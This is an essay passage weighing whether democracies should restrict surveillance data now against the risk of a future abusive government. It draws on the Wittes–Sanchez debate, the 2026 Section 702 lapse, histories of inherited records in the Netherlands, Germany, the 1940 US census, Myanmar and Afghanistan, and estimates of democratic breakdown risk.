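By the end, the two sides were closer than Wittes's title suggests. Wittes had called the NSA's tools dangerous, said his confidence depended on sound rules and compliance, and accepted that a democracy could reasonably choose more or less restraint. Cordero acknowledged that congressional oversight "waxes and wanes" and that the NSA had told Congress of twelve cases of employee wrongdoing in ten years. Sanchez agreed that the United States would not give up foreign spying, and said he had not seen anyone seriously propose it. He also accepted that a safer architecture might reduce the NSA's capability.

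The remaining dispute was whether a government should leave some systems unbuilt even under the best rules imaginable. Wittes presented a choice between giving up a surveillance capability and debating the rules for its use. This leaves out an option Sanchez described, in which the government keeps the power to tap but builds the system so that officials need a company's help. Wittes's argument is stronger against deleting data, which does give up a capability.

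### Balkin's two kinds of surveillance state

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, had already suggested a way to combine rules with deletion. In his 2008 essay he argues that the United States is becoming a "National Surveillance State", which governs by collecting and analysing information about populations. He does not mean a police state. Governments need a great deal of data to pay welfare benefits or enforce laws against discrimination at work, and he expects this way of governing to be as permanent as the welfare state. He concludes that Americans can choose only what sort of surveillance state they will have.

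He calls an authoritarian information state both a glutton and a miser because it collects as much information as it can and keeps that information, and its own workings, secret. He calls a democratic one a gourmet and a philanthropist because it collects only what it needs, regularly discards it, and shares its laws and much of its knowledge with the public. When a democratic state can't destroy data, perhaps because copies exist in many places, it strictly regulates later use.

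Orin Kerr, another law professor, thought Balkin had misdescribed the change. In the abstract of his reply, posted as The Volokh Conspiracy's *The National Surveillance State*, Kerr calls it a technology problem rather than a new form of governance. He argues that the government's goals are the same, but computers have changed how people can learn what others are doing. On that view, which is close to Wittes's, the old legal rules need adjusting to new tools.

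Balkin also relies heavily on institutions, and says overseeing executive officials may be the most important goal of all. But he expects little from Congress, which he thinks oversees surveillance properly only when the two parties share power. Even then, an administration can brief a few legislators and forbid them to discuss the briefing with their own staff. He would also place inspectors with the highest security clearances inside the executive branch, and have systems automatically record every act of surveillance so that auditors can look for abuse. EFF relied on such records when it found the police searches connected with protests.

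The laws he proposes would also require agencies to destroy some kinds of data after a set time, unless they had good reason to keep it. He calls this government "amnesia". Wittes treats improving the rules as the alternative to giving up capability, but a deletion deadline improves the rules and also gives up capability.

### Is the fear itself the problem?

In *Tyrannophobia* (2009), the law professors Eric Posner of the University of Chicago and Adrian Vermeule of Harvard argue that the fear of dictatorship, which they call a dominant theme in American politics, is irrational and has hindered needed reforms to the country's institutions. They argue that the United States has never had a dictatorship and has never been likely to have one. They find it implausible that the fear prevented dictatorship by keeping Americans on guard, and think the evidence better supports other explanations.

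If they are right, the first premise of the case for restricting now is weak and the fifth is weaker still, since the precaution has drawbacks and the danger is tiny. But the 220 years without a dictator, from 1789 to their paper, can't alone show that the risk is that low. If the yearly risk were 1.4 percent, there would still be a 5 percent chance of such a run, and about a one in eight chance of a dictatorship in any decade, though the true risk may be far lower. The record also omits oppression short of dictatorship, such as the Black Codes.

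Vermeule has also argued that people can panic about government power. Reason's *And the Sanity of Crowds* summarises his idea of "libertarian panics", in which people decide that a small legal change has put them on the road to serfdom, much as others overreact to a terrorist attack. That is a fair answer to Sanchez, because a frightened public may also demand too many restrictions after a leak. It does not show how often this has happened, and the *Reason* article points to a critique of the idea by Gene Healy, a former student of Vermeule's.

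Nobody seems to have measured the harm done by fear of government. Posner has called this fear far more serious than the fear of flying, which may have led to more than 1,500 extra road deaths in the year after the 2001 attacks as people drove instead. Reason's *'Libertarian Paranoia' Is the Newest Fad in Politics* asks how many people the fear of government killed in the same period, and complains that neither Posner nor his fellow critic Cass Sunstein offers specifics. A review for the Mises Institute, a libertarian organisation, adds that caution may be sensible when nobody knows how likely a disastrous president is.

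Posner and Vermeule are also awkward allies for Wittes. In their later book *The Executive Unbound* they call the legally constrained president "a historical curiosity", as Healy notes in a review. They think voters, rather than Congress or the courts, restrain presidents. If so, the certifications and court reviews Cordero described do little against a determined president, and nearly all the protection comes from elections. Anyone relying on both law and elections has to explain why these two critics of tyrannophobia are wrong about the law.

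Posner's tone changed somewhat once Donald Trump ran for president. In *Is America Heading Toward Dictatorship?*, Posner (2015) answered no and joked that he was in a minority of perhaps two people. In 2016 he linked to his thoughts on Trump and executive power and asked, "Does this make me a tyrannophobe?" He later wrote a book about demagogues, but The Nation's *Eric Posner's Democracy for the Few* argues that he had not really changed his mind.

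The elections of November 2026 gave some new evidence for relying on law and elections. Neil Buchanan, a legal scholar and self-described ultra-pessimist, had said many times that no defeat, however large, would stop Trump and his party from staging a coup. After the Republicans lost the midterms, Buchanan (2026), in *Post-Stalinist Republicanism and the Urgent Need for Democrats to Be Bold*, admitted that the results seemed to have proved him wrong. Beauchamp (2026), in *The new consensus about Trump and democracy is wrong*, had long argued that Trump was failing to rig elections, but now warns against deciding that the danger was never real. Danner (2026), in *Trump’s Constitutional Dictatorship*, argued in August, before the vote, that Trump had already imposed a dictatorship.

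### The argument over Section 702 in 2026

Politicians still make Cordero's case. In March 2026 Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, urged Congress to renew Section 702, which was about to expire. Himes (2026) called it the country's "most rigorously overseen" foreign intelligence tool and said there had been "zero evidence of intentional abuse" since Congress made 56 reforms in 2024.

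A lack of evidence of abuse is reassuring only if someone is still looking for it. Reason's *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'* (2026) responded that it was unclear how anyone would hear of abuse, because the administration had gutted the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews such programmes. Trump had fired all three of the board's Democrats, according to Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026), and the FBI had closed an internal audit office. Cordero had warned that compliance depends on the people who check it.

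Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, partly because some of its supporters had lost confidence in the people who would use it. Lawfare, a national security publication, had reported that some Democrats who might otherwise have voted to renew it were reluctant to give such a powerful tool to an administration they didn't trust. Common Dreams reported that Senator Mark Warner, who supports the programme, voted against advancing the bill after Trump chose a loyalist, Bill Pulte, as acting director of national intelligence. *As Threat Level Reaches “Highest It’s Ever Been,” Trump Sidelines Key Counterterror* (Scher, 2026) also blames Trump for refusing to renew the law unless Congress linked it to a bill on voting. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Section 702's supporters were trying in November to revive it through the annual defence bill,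 although the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform it.

Congress withheld a surveillance power from a sitting president by letting the law lapse, which Wittes could cite as proof that institutions work. But Warner and the hesitant Democrats were worried about who would hold the capability, not about the rules, which many of them had supported in 2024. The same worry is behind the case for restricting data now. They also acted after the person they were worried about had taken office, and letting a law expire does not in itself delete the messages that agencies have already collected.

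## What new regimes did with records they inherited

Records can outlast the government that made them, which is premise 2 of the case for restricting surveillance data now. Premise 4, that inheriting records makes repression worse, is harder to test because it requires knowing what the same regime would have done without them. A secret police force may have a list and still catch most of its victims in other ways.

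### German police files after 1933

The political police of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy after the First World War, watched both Communists and Nazis because both wanted to overthrow the republic. Prussia had the largest force. When Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, his ally Hermann Göring took control of the Prussian police and kept their files and many of their officers. Rudolf Diels, who had monitored Communists for the republic, became the first head of the Gestapo.

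The Reichstag, the parliament building, burned on the night of 27 February, less than a month after Hitler took office. Police began arresting Communists within hours, working partly from lists that officers had drawn up under earlier governments, and held thousands within days.

The Nazi government had ways to find Communists besides police lists. The Communist Party was legal and held 100 seats in parliament, so its leaders were public figures, and neighbours knew its local organisers. Göring had also enrolled tens of thousands of stormtroopers as auxiliary police, and they had been fighting Communists in the streets for years. Informers led the police to the party's leader, Ernst Thälmann, on 3 March. The government would almost certainly have crushed the party that spring without any lists, but more organisers might have had time to hide or leave the country.

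Police in Berlin and other cities had also kept lists of men they suspected of homosexual acts, which German law had punished since 1871. They used these "pink lists" in cases of blackmail and prostitution, and in the 1920s the Berlin police largely left the city's gay bars alone. In October 1934 the Gestapo told local forces to send in the names they had.

Large-scale persecution came later. German courts convicted fewer than a thousand men in 1933 and more than 8,000 in 1937, after the government widened the law in 1935 and set up a central office to enforce it in 1936. If the old lists had been the main cause, convictions should have jumped sooner. The lists gave the Gestapo a first set of names, but interrogators then forced arrested men to name others, and neighbours and colleagues denounced many more. By 1945 the courts had convicted about 50,000 men, and the police had sent between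 5,000 and 15,000 to concentration camps.

Democracies also inherit records and laws. West Germany kept the Nazi version of Paragraph 175, which criminalised sex between men, until 1969 and convicted roughly another 50,000 men under it. Volinz (2025), in *Authoritarian Surveillance*, summarises research by Lucas Melgaço on Brazil, where democratic governments have struggled to give up the surveillance tools and structures that the military dictatorship left behind.

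### The Dutch population register

The most often cited case is the Netherlands, where German occupiers took over an unusually good population register. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001), a history of how governments have misused population data, describes its origins. In 1938 H. W. Methorst, director of the Dutch statistics office, reported rapid progress on a system that would follow each resident "from cradle to grave". He expected it to simplify the work of town halls and help social researchers. The cards included each person's religion.

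After Germany invaded in May 1940, the occupiers could not rely on the register to identify everyone they considered Jewish. Its cards recorded the religion people had declared, whereas the Nazis defined Jews mainly by their grandparents. According to The National WWII Museum's *Jewish Resistance in Amsterdam*, the difficulty of telling who was Jewish led Arthur Seyss-Inquart, the Austrian Nazi who ran the occupation, to order Jews to register themselves. His order of January 1941 covered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent.

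Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, finds that hardly anyone refused to register. Of the 160,820 people who registered, the occupiers classed about 140,000 as Jews. Clerks added the information to the existing population cards, then made two copies of a separate card catalogue of Jews, one for the German office that chose whom to deport. J. L. Lentz, the Dutch official in charge of the registers, organised this work and a similar register of Roma. He also designed an identity card that was very hard to forge. The card was new, since the pre-war government had refused to make such cards compulsory, but it was effective partly because officials could check it against the old register.

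The catalogue took months, even with 25 typists from the Jewish Council, the body through which the Germans controlled the Jewish population. A wartime document on the history education site Lernen aus der Geschichte gives the complete count as of 27 August 1941. Rather than wait for the catalogue, the German security police had been demanding lists from town halls, province by province, since January. Trains to the death camps began leaving in July 1942.

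### Why so many Dutch Jews died

About three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands did not survive the Holocaust, a far higher share than in Belgium or France. The three countries differed in many ways besides their records, and officials registered Jews in all of them. Advocates of data protection still often attribute the higher Dutch death rate to the register. Responsible Data's *Dangerous Data*, for example, suggests that the three countries' death rates show how effective the Dutch system was.

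The historians Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller have compared them in detail. Most of the figures below come from their essay for the Anne Frank House, *The Netherlands*. The arrest figures come from their longer comparison for the European Holocaust Research Infrastructure (EHRI), *General Introduction Part II*.

| | Netherlands | Belgium | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jews in 1940 | 140,000 | 66,000 | 320,000 |
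| Share who did not survive | about 74% | about 38% | about 25% |
| Who governed | German civilians, with strong SS and Nazi Party influence | German army | German army in the north and west; French government at Vichy |
| Share of victims whom ordinary local police arrested | 24% | 17% | at least 61%, including deaths in French camps |
| When organised help with hiding spread | After May 1943 | Autumn 1942 | Autumn 1942 |

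Griffioen and Zeller give the most weight to the type of occupation. In the Netherlands the German police ran the deportations without having to consult the army or a national government, which let them plan and use deception. They issued tens of thousands of temporary exemptions, which encouraged people to stay at their registered addresses, and later withdrew them. They sent Jewish men to labour camps inside the country, then in October 1942 seized the men and their families at the same time, more than 12,000 people in all, and deported almost all of them that month. In Belgium, by contrast, the police began with violent street roundups, and many of the remaining Jews went into hiding at once.

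They also stress how late hiding networks grew in the Netherlands. In Belgium and France, the networks expanded when the Germans began conscripting workers for German factories in autumn 1942, because non-Jewish men needed hiding places too. In the Netherlands, the networks expanded about eight months later, after the Germans had deported most of the Jews who would die.

Police cooperation only partly explains why Jewish death rates differed between France, Belgium and the Netherlands. French police arrested the largest share of victims, yet France had the lowest death rate. The Vichy government, which had offered to hand over foreign Jews, stopped the mass arrests in September 1942 after protests from bishops and pressure from the United States, and the Germans had too few men to continue at the same pace. Police cooperation explains more of the difference between Belgium and the Netherlands.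 Ordinary Dutch police arrested almost 19 percent of all Jews in the country, against 7 percent in Belgium. EHRI concludes that this accounts for about a third of the gap in death rates, assuming that nobody else would have caught the same people.

Geography may have made it harder for Jews to hide in the Netherlands or escape from it. The country is flat, crowded and almost without forest, and it was bordered only by Germany, occupied Belgium and the sea. Griffioen and Zeller doubt that this was decisive, because from mid-1943 between 200,000 and 300,000 Dutch men hid from forced labour. Croes replies that more Jews might still have survived in a country with more remote places to go.

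Griffioen and Zeller's ranking does not include registers. But another historian, J. C. H. Blom, gave most weight to the efficiency of the Dutch civil service, especially its almost complete registration of the population and its identity cards. Seltzer and Anderson also say the registers played an important role in the arrests.

Croes and his colleague Peter Tammes tried to test such explanations by comparing towns within the Netherlands. They matched the lists of Jews that town halls had compiled for the German authorities in 1941 and 1942 against a memorial book of the dead, which gave them survival rates for 306 towns, covering 126,619 people. After the war, the Dutch government destroyed the registration forms and told towns to send in, for destruction, every population card marked with a J. The study was possible only because many town halls had kept copies of their lists.

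Jewish survival rates in the Netherlands varied widely, from 20 percent in the province of Drenthe to 56 percent in Zeeland. Neighbouring towns could also differ. In Aalten, near the German border, 59 percent of 78 Jews survived, compared with 19 percent of 260 in Winterswijk. Among the 47 towns with at least 100 Jewish residents, fewer Jews survived where more of the local policemen were pro-German. More survived where a larger share of the Jews had converted to Christianity, which Croes attributes partly to the converts' contacts with non-Jews. Neither having a pro-German mayor nor the local vote for the Dutch Nazi party made a significant difference.

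Croes concludes that registration did not doom Jews, because officials registered them in the same way everywhere. He is right that registered people could still escape. In Amsterdam, from September 1942, about half the Jews whom the Germans ordered to report for transport failed to appear. But it doesn't follow, as he claims, that registration cannot explain the low national survival rate. Uniform registration can't explain why a smaller share of Jews survived in Winterswijk than in Aalten, but it could still have made every town more dangerous. No Dutch province reached Belgium's average survival rate of 60 percent, which is consistent with some national cause, though the German police's freedom of action would fit the pattern as well as the register does.

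Seltzer and Anderson say that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and that the best explanation is that the refugees avoided registering. This comparison might isolate the effect of registration, but Croes's data count against their claim. He found no nationwide difference in survival between German and Dutch Jews, although Jews of other nationalities survived at a higher rate than either.

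Croes's own explanation is the ferocity of the hunt for people in hiding. He estimates that the police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 of some 28,000 Jews in hiding, compared with at most 8,240 in Belgium, where about as many hid. A gang of 54 Dutch Nazis, who earned a bounty for each person, seized more than 8,000 Jews in Amsterdam, though it is unclear how many of these had been in hiding. Griffioen and Zeller put the share caught at about a third, because they think the figure of 12,000 includes people the Germans punished for offences such as shopping at the wrong hour.

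The register may also have helped with this hunt, since someone living under a false name needed papers that would pass a check. Nobody has measured how much it contributed to the Dutch death toll, but it was probably a lesser cause than the freedom of the German police and the shortage of hiding places.

### The attack on the Amsterdam registry

Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam* describes how nine members of the Dutch resistance, dressed as police officers, overpowered the guards at the city's registry on the evening of 27 March 1943. They emptied filing cabinets onto the floor, soaked the papers in fuel and set off explosives. Their group forged identity cards and feared that officials would expose the forgeries by comparing them with the register.

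Amsterdam's population registry held data on more than 70,000 Jews, according to TracesOfWar's *Raid on the Population Registry of Amsterdam*. The raid achieved less than the attackers had hoped, burning about 15 percent of the cards by the usual estimate. The German occupiers executed 12 people for taking part.

Even if the March 1943 attack on Amsterdam's population registry had destroyed every record, it would have come late. Deportations had been under way for eight months, and the German deportation office had its own catalogue of Jews. People already living on forged papers had the most to gain, because officials would find it harder to disprove a false card once the matching record had burned. In April 1944, at the resistance's request, British aircraft bombed the building in The Hague that housed the central register, killing about 60 people, most of them staff. By then, the last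 big roundup in Amsterdam had already taken place, in September 1943.

### The 1940 census in the United States

The United States government misused its census without a change of regime. The census law of 1929 promised that officials would never use people's answers against them. In late 1939 the Justice Department and military intelligence proposed giving investigators access to individual answers, but opposition led by the census director, William Austin, defeated the plan. Austin had to retire in early 1941. Anderson and Seltzer, in *Discussion*, use government archives to show that his successor, J. C. Capt, began working to undo the promise within days of his appointment.

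Two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the Census Bureau issued the first of several special reports on people of Japanese ancestry. In January it gave the army a count for each census tract, a neighbourhood-sized area. In late February it sent a senior statistician to the army's headquarters in San Francisco. It also supplied maps with the number of Japanese Americans on every city block. Congress suspended census confidentiality rules only in late March, after the bureau had provided much of this help.

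The block counts contained no names, and a later census director argued that the law had protected only individuals. But soldiers can use a count for a single block to decide where to go. Seltzer and Anderson call such figures "mesodata" because they fall between large-area totals and personal records, and note that legal safeguards usually cover only the personal records.

The bureau gave out names as well. It denied this for decades, until Anderson and Seltzer found the paperwork in another department's files. Scientific American's *Confirmed* reports that in August 1943 the Treasury Department, which then oversaw the Secret Service, asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area and got them in seven days. The list had 79 names, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007), and sharing it was legal by then. The researchers suspect the bureau replied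 so quickly because it already had a routine for such requests, but they have found no similar list for the West Coast.

The army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from their homes and confined them in camps. Okamura's *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*, a statement to a federal commission, quotes the War Department's report on the operation, which called the 1940 census "the most important single source of information" before the removal. The army would probably have gone ahead without the census. Soldiers posted notices ordering everyone of Japanese ancestry in an area to report, and nearly everyone obeyed, so the army needed the census more to plan trains and camps than to find people. LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible* credits the data with the speed of the operation. A slower removal would have given opponents inside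 the government, including FBI director J. Edgar Hoover, more time to object. Hoover thought nobody had made the security case for the removal.

In Hawaii, the data alone did little to determine whether people were interned. The same census counted more than 150,000 people of Japanese ancestry there, more than on the West Coast, but the authorities interned fewer than 2,000 of them, largely because the islands' economy depended on the rest.

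### Myanmar after the 2021 coup

Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021 from the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi, which had expanded surveillance in the preceding years in the name of fighting crime. It had just installed more than 300 cameras in the capital, made by the Chinese company Huawei, with software that could recognise faces and number plates. Anyone buying a SIM card had to show identity papers, and regulators had been pressing telephone companies to install equipment for intercepting calls and messages.

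On 13 February 2021, less than two weeks after seizing power, Myanmar's generals suspended the parts of a 2017 privacy law that required a warrant for searches and interception. The same day, they restored a rule, abolished by the elected government, that households report overnight guests to local officials. This gave them a surveillance system that needed no new technology.

The telephone companies were a stronger obstacle, which fits Sanchez's argument about architecture. Telenor, a Norwegian firm with about 18 million customers in Myanmar, said it would not activate the interception equipment and decided to leave the country. But it had already complied with orders for some customers' data, and the new owners received its records when the sale of the business closed in March 2022.

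It is hard to tell how much difference the inherited systems made. There is good evidence that the army wanted them, but little evidence links particular arrests to the cameras. The army already controlled the police, because the constitution had left it in charge of the home affairs ministry throughout the civilian years. Its soldiers detained Suu Kyi and other leading politicians on the morning of the coup, and it later relied heavily on informers. Without the new systems, it would still have shot protesters and raided homes. The phone records probably mattered more than the cameras, because they could connect a known activist to contacts whom no informer had noticed.

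### The biometric databases left in Afghanistan

When the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, they acquired databases that the United States and its allies had paid for. One was a personnel and payroll system for the army and police with about half a million records. It tied pay to biometric identification to stop commanders from collecting wages for soldiers who did not exist. It also held the names of recruits' relatives and of the tribal elders who had vouched for the recruits. The interior ministry had a separate biometric system for identifying criminals and insurgents.

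The Taliban also captured some of the handheld scanners that American troops had used, but they could not reach the American military's master database, which was in the United States. It is uncertain how much of the other data they could open and search.

Human Rights Watch reported in November 2021 that Taliban fighters had killed or abducted former soldiers, police and intelligence officers despite a promised amnesty, and had found some of them through employment records left by the old government. In 2022 it described a former commander who said his captors had scanned his fingerprints and irises, apparently to check who he was. The United Nations mission in Afghanistan counted at least 218 killings of former officials and members of the security forces by the middle of 2023, almost half of them in the first four and a half months of Taliban rule.

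Many of the victims would have been in danger even without the records, since in a village everyone knows who joined the army. The Taliban also told former soldiers to register for letters guaranteeing their safety, and then killed some of those who came. The inherited records were probably most dangerous to people who had moved to a city where nobody knew them, because their fingerprints could identify them even if they had changed their names.

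### Could a new regime build the records itself?

Defenders of data collection can accept all of this and still reject premise 4. They argue that dictatorships have built registers from nothing, so if a democracy declines to keep records, a later dictatorship would only need some time to collect them.

In France, the lack of census data on religion delayed the German occupiers by less than a month. The census had not asked about religion since 1872, so the Germans inherited no list of Jews. In late September 1940 they ordered Jews in the occupied zone to register by 20 October, and nearly 150,000 people in and around Paris did so. French police turned the answers into a card index. In July 1942, according to EHRI, they used lists drawn from French files to arrest almost 13,000 people in the Paris region. The lists had about 27,000 names, and many of the people the police missed had heard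 rumours or warnings and left home.

The Nazi government's 1939 census of Germany included a card on which people had to say whether any of their grandparents were Jewish. Historians dispute how far the police used those cards for deportations, because the Gestapo also required Jewish organisations to keep membership indexes.

In all these places the regime also inherited clerks who processed the forms, police who enforced the order, and a public in which most people were used to answering official questions truthfully. Restricting surveillance data leaves all of these in place, and they are why French officials could produce a list of Jews so quickly even though the country had kept none since 1872.

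A list of Jews was also much quicker to make than the records the Stasi wanted, which covered what people thought and whom they talked to. The Stasi started in 1950 with fewer than 3,000 staff. In June 1953 a workers' uprising spread across East Germany and caught it unprepared, and the party dismissed the minister in charge. By 1989 it had about 91,000 employees and more than a hundred kilometres of files. A dictatorship can evidently create pervasive surveillance without inheriting much of it, but doing so by hand took the Stasi decades.

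### What a delay is worth

The value of delay, which is usually said to be greatest in a regime's first months, depends on when the regime wants to strike. The Dutch catalogue of Jews was complete by the end of August 1941, and the deportations did not start until the following July, so the occupiers would still have been ready if they had needed six more months to finish it. In France the gap between registration and the mass arrests was even longer.

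Only four weeks passed between Hitler's appointment and the Reichstag fire, and the police would have needed far longer to compile new lists of Communist organisers across the country. In Afghanistan, the killing was heaviest at the start, when thousands of people were trying to leave the country.

A delay also has to come when people can use it. Organised hiding began eight months earlier in Belgium than in the Netherlands, and EHRI considers that head start crucial for many Jews. It helped because Belgian Jews had already seen the roundups and had resistance groups to turn to. Dutch Jews had about 18 months between the order to register and the first trains to the death camps, but few knew what was coming, and there were hardly any networks to hide them.

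### Records that nobody can make afterwards

A stronger reply is that no regime can recreate certain records, because people supply the information only while it seems harmless. A government can order people to declare their ancestry and check the answers against birth certificates. But no Communist would have filled in a questionnaire about party membership in March 1933, and Afghan soldiers gave their fingerprints to get paid.

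Rwanda is an extreme case because the records helped to create the groups. Seltzer and Anderson describe how, in the 1930s, Belgian colonial officials used a population register to fix who was "Hutu" and who was "Tutsi", categories that had until then been fairly loose. Later governments kept the register and its identity cards for decades. By April 1994, no official could have persuaded people to register as Tutsi, but the organisers of the genocide already had the information and used it to plan killings, though historians have yet to establish its exact role.

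Human memory can replace some missing records. The Gestapo learned about past associations by interrogating people, and Rwandan killers often knew their victims as neighbours. But a denunciation requires someone to have noticed, and it may be false. In the invented city, friends and colleagues could name the well-known organisers of a march, but not a stranger who parked two streets away and went home early. Two years of plate scans might identify that stranger. Deleting the scans would protect the stranger only if nobody else, such as a phone company with old location records, had kept the same information.

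## How well elections protect against misuse

People who would rather rely on institutions expect voters to keep out a government that would misuse inherited records, or to remove it before it does much harm. Political scientists estimate that democracies in wealthy countries very rarely break down. But a government can misuse records without ending democracy, and voters can punish it only if they find out.

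### From coups to elected leaders

Army officers overthrew most of the democracies that fell between the 1950s and the 1980s. Since then, elected leaders have done most of the damage, through backsliding. *Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman, 2021) attributes 76 percent of the democratic breakdowns recorded since 1972 by Freedom House, which rates countries' political rights and civil liberties, to incumbents and 23 percent to coups.

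Elected leaders have not become much more dangerous to democracy. *Why Democracies Survive* (Brownlee and Miao, 2022) studied 235 periods of democracy between 1920 and 2019. It found that after 2000 the yearly risk of a coup fell by 0.9 percentage points and the risk of a takeover by an elected leader rose by 0.6 points, so democracies were slightly safer on balance.

Ginsburg and Huq (2017), in *What is the Shadow on Democracy?*, thought that the United States was more likely to suffer a slow decline than a sudden collapse. A would-be autocrat has good reason to prefer a slow decline, because it consists of many small legal changes that may each look defensible, whereas a coup gives opponents an obvious moment to resist.

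A slow decline also gives voters more chances to remove the government, because it keeps holding elections. Brownlee and Miao cite a 2018 study of 35 regimes that held real but unfair elections after the Cold War. More than half had since become democracies, and fewer than a fifth had turned into lasting one-party rule. To stay in power indefinitely, a leader needs enough supporters to defeat both his rivals and former allies who balk at dictatorship.

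### How much wealth protects

In 1997 the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975 (about $16,400 a year in 2017 prices). Brownlee and Miao found much the same pattern over a century, leaving out income from oil. They estimated that an average democracy with an income per person of $1,000 has slightly more than a one in three chance of lasting another twenty years. The chance is 75 percent at $10,000 and 97 percent at $20,000, where the yearly risk of collapse is about 0.15 percent.

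Turkey is the main exception. It stopped meeting the minimum standard for a democracy between 2016 and 2018, when it was 70 percent richer than Argentina had been. Treisman's richest case is Hungary, with an income of $26,000 per person, because two of his databases count its democracy as having failed in 2018. Excluding foreign invasions, he found no democracy that had failed at a higher income or after more than 52 years. The United States had an income of $55,000 per person in 2018 and, on most measures, had been a democracy for far longer than 52 years.

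Treisman used those patterns to estimate the yearly risk that a country with America's income, growth and political history would stop being a democracy. His estimate depended on the definition of democracy. The twenty-year figures in the table are based on a constant yearly risk.

| Database | What counts as a breakdown | Yearly risk | Risk over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical Index | The country no longer holds competitive elections | 0.00002% | close to zero |
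| Polity | Its score falls below 6 on a scale from −10 to 10 | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| V-Dem | It drops from "electoral democracy" to autocracy | 0.07% | 1.4% |
| Freedom House | Its rating falls from "free" to "partly free" or "not free" | 0.6% | 11% |

The highest figure is probably the most relevant to surveillance, because Freedom House's rating includes civil liberties. The twenty-year column is also more relevant than the yearly one, even for a city that keeps its plate scans for only two years, because the risk lasts as long as the policy does. The city keeps replacing old scans with new ones, so a bad government would find two years' worth whenever it took power.

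### Why the estimates may be too low

Treisman warned against taking his exact numbers too seriously. His models use a country's income, growth, and past and latest democracy scores, but don't account for who is in office or what that person intends. In his V-Dem model, a drop of 0.1 in the democracy score, which runs from 0 to 1, more than triples the yearly risk, though for the United States it would still be only about a quarter of one percent.

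He also checked how well income and the strength of the state, measured with data up to 1999, would have predicted the number of democratic failures between 2000 and 2018. The predictions were close on three of the databases. On V-Dem, they gave 19 failures when 40 occurred, although adding further measures raised the prediction to 46. No democracy as rich and old as the United States has ever failed, so any estimate for it extrapolates beyond past cases.

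The scores have since fallen sharply. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to grade countries. Its *Democracy Report 2026* removed the United States from its list of liberal democracies for the first time in over 50 years. The country remains an electoral democracy because its elections still meet V-Dem's standard, but the limits on its government no longer do. Its score on the liberal index fell 24 percent in 2025, and its rank dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 countries, according to *US democracy score drops 24% in a single year*. Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for democracy worldwide, notes that V-Dem also counted Italy and the United Kingdom among ten countries newly moving towards autocracy.

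Bright Line Watch, which surveys American political scientists, found a similar drop in their average rating of American democracy, from 67 out of 100 after the 2024 election to 55 in February 2025.

Such grades depend on experts' judgement. *Global Challenges to Democracy* describes a critique by the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng, who suspect that experts have become stricter over time and so report a decline that more objective indicators do not show. Stricter grading could explain a slow worldwide decline better than it could explain a 24 percent fall in one country in one year.

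Susan Stokes, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, questions whether wealth protects democracies as much as these models suggest. In her book *The Backsliders* (2025), she finds that economic inequality predicts which democracies erode, while national wealth and the age of the democracy matter much less. Treisman found no link with inequality, but both may be right, because he counted complete breakdowns and she counted erosion, which is much more common. If so, wealth does more to keep elections going than to keep officials from abusing their power between elections.

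### Erosion without breakdown

Brownlee and Miao made a similar distinction and found it reassuring. They counted 30 countries where democracy declined substantially between 2000 and 2019, and 22 of these had not broken down. They described backsliding as an ailment from which democracies usually recover. But they also cited research covering the years since 1900, in which more than two thirds of the democracies that declined eventually failed. Their own count ends in 2019, so the 22 include any country that was still getting worse that year but had not yet broken down.

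Yascha Mounk objected to this in a reply, *The Danger Is Real* (2022), because Brownlee and Miao had listed Hungary and the United States among the survivors. Events in Hungary have since favoured Brownlee and Miao, who predicted an ordinary end to Viktor Orbán's rule. He lost an election in April 2026, eight years after V-Dem reclassified Hungary as an autocracy, though it took voters sixteen years to remove him.

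In *The Value of "Tyrannophobia"*, Ginsburg (2022) argued that democratic erosion matters more than democratic collapse, and that much more erosion could occur in the United States without a collapse. He also thought that worrying about tyranny helps to prevent it. If he is right, the low historical rates of democratic collapse partly reflect precautions people took out of fear, so we cannot conclude from them that precautions are unnecessary.

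In *A Quiet Consensus*, a reply to their critics, Brownlee and Miao conceded that they had underestimated the threat that backsliding itself poses to human rights. This matters more here than any of the rates, because premise 1 requires only that a rich democracy get an abusive government within twenty years, which is much more likely than its becoming a dictatorship.

### Surveillance that voters didn't know about

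In October 1963 Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, approved FBI wiretaps on Martin Luther King. Three months later agents began hiding microphones in King's hotel rooms. In November 1964 the FBI mailed him a tape of the recordings and an anonymous letter, which he took as an attempt to make him kill himself.

The FBI also used surveillance to help a president's election campaign. In August 1964 Lyndon Johnson wanted a smooth Democratic convention in Atlantic City, but black Mississippians had come to challenge their state's all-white delegation. At the White House's request, the FBI sent a team that tapped Martin Luther King's hotel telephone, bugged an office used by civil rights groups, and passed what it heard about their plans to Johnson's staff. The United States held competitive elections at the time, although southern states kept most black citizens from voting.

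Voters did not stop any of this, because they knew almost nothing about it. The FBI ended COINTELPRO, its wider programme of covert action against political groups, in April 1971, some weeks after burglars stole files from a small FBI office in Pennsylvania and mailed them to newspapers.

Voters did not punish Richard Nixon for Watergate in the 1972 election. On 17 June police caught five men in the Democratic Party's national offices, where they had returned to fix a wiretap they had planted in May. By October the *Washington Post* had linked the break-in to Nixon's campaign. In November he won 49 states and the popular vote by 23 points, a margin too large for the wiretap to explain.

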